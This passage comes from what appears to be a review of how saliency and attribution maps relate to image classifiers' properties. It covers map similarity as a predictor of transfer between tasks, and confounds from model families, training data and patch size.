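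The thesis also reports that attribution methods helped people find biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding networks in complex ones. One possible reason is that a map shows which parts of an image a network depends on, but not which features it uses there. Two networks can depend on the same object and still use very different features of it. In the 2025 survey, for example, adversarial training raised the average shape bias from 0.29 to 0.72, while object focus stayed almost the same.

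### Similar maps and transfer between tasks

In *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2019) predicted transfer from the similarity of different networks' maps, not from their sharpness. They reasoned that if two networks trained for different tasks produce similar maps for the same images, what one has learned is likely to be useful for the other's task.

The similarity of two networks' saliency maps is largely independent of their sharpness. If two networks give a four-pixel image the maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), both maps are as sparse as possible, but their normalised inner product is 0. If two other networks give the diffuse maps (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), the similarity is 0.97. A prediction based on similarity would therefore be that transfer works better between the second pair, although their maps look less focused.

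A similarity score also describes a pair of networks, so it can't show which one has better features. And two maps may be alike mainly because a photograph contains only one conspicuous object, as the work of Kadir and colleagues suggests. A fixed map that is bright in the centre, like the one in the ClickMe study, would be a useful control here too.

### Model families, training data and resolution

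Many networks in a survey are versions of one design in several sizes, or start from the same pretrained weights, so they are not independent evidence. If 300 networks come from 30 families of near-copies, the survey contains closer to 30 independent observations than 300. A correlation of 0.2 is statistically significant with 300 independent networks, but with 30 it would have to exceed about 0.36.

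Correlations can also reverse between model families. In the survey by Hesse and colleagues, convolutional networks that were more robust to adversarial attacks tended to be less robust to corruption and to new kinds of image, while transformers that were more robust to attacks tended to be more robust to both. The negative relationship appeared only among convolutional networks trained on the smaller version of ImageNet. A correlation over the whole collection therefore depends partly on how many networks of each kind are in it.

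Even a reliable correlation across networks doesn't predict the effect of changing a network. Accuracy and adversarial robustness rise together across the 326 networks, but in the matched comparison, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. Better training data could produce the overall correlation by improving both. It could also explain correlations with object focus, because larger training sets improved most of the qualities in the survey.

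Differences in training data are hard to separate from differences in design. The ordinary vision transformers in the RIVAL10 study were trained on a larger version of ImageNet than the ResNets, and the CLIP networks on a different collection of images with text. Moayeri and colleagues included DeiTs partly because they are transformers trained on the same data as the ResNets. But DeiTs are also trained with much heavier image augmentation, so they differ from the ordinary transformers in both data and augmentation.

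Saliency maps also differ in resolution, which has nothing to do with what a network has learned. Moayeri and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps of transformers were patchy, while those of ResNets usually had one or two compact bright areas. In the patch-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues, coarse methods such as Grad-CAM did slightly better when the image was divided into fewer, larger patches, so the choice of patch size can favour one kind of map.

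Patch size can create a correlation between a map's appearance and a network's behaviour. A transformer with 16-by-16-pixel patches divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares, and one with 32-by-32-pixel patches divides it into 49. Larger patches make a patch-level map coarser, and in the RIVAL10 tests they also lowered relative foreground sensitivity. In a survey that included both patch sizes, coarser maps would therefore go with greater reliance on the background, even if the maps contained no information about that reliance. Comparing only transformers with the same patch size would avoid this problem.
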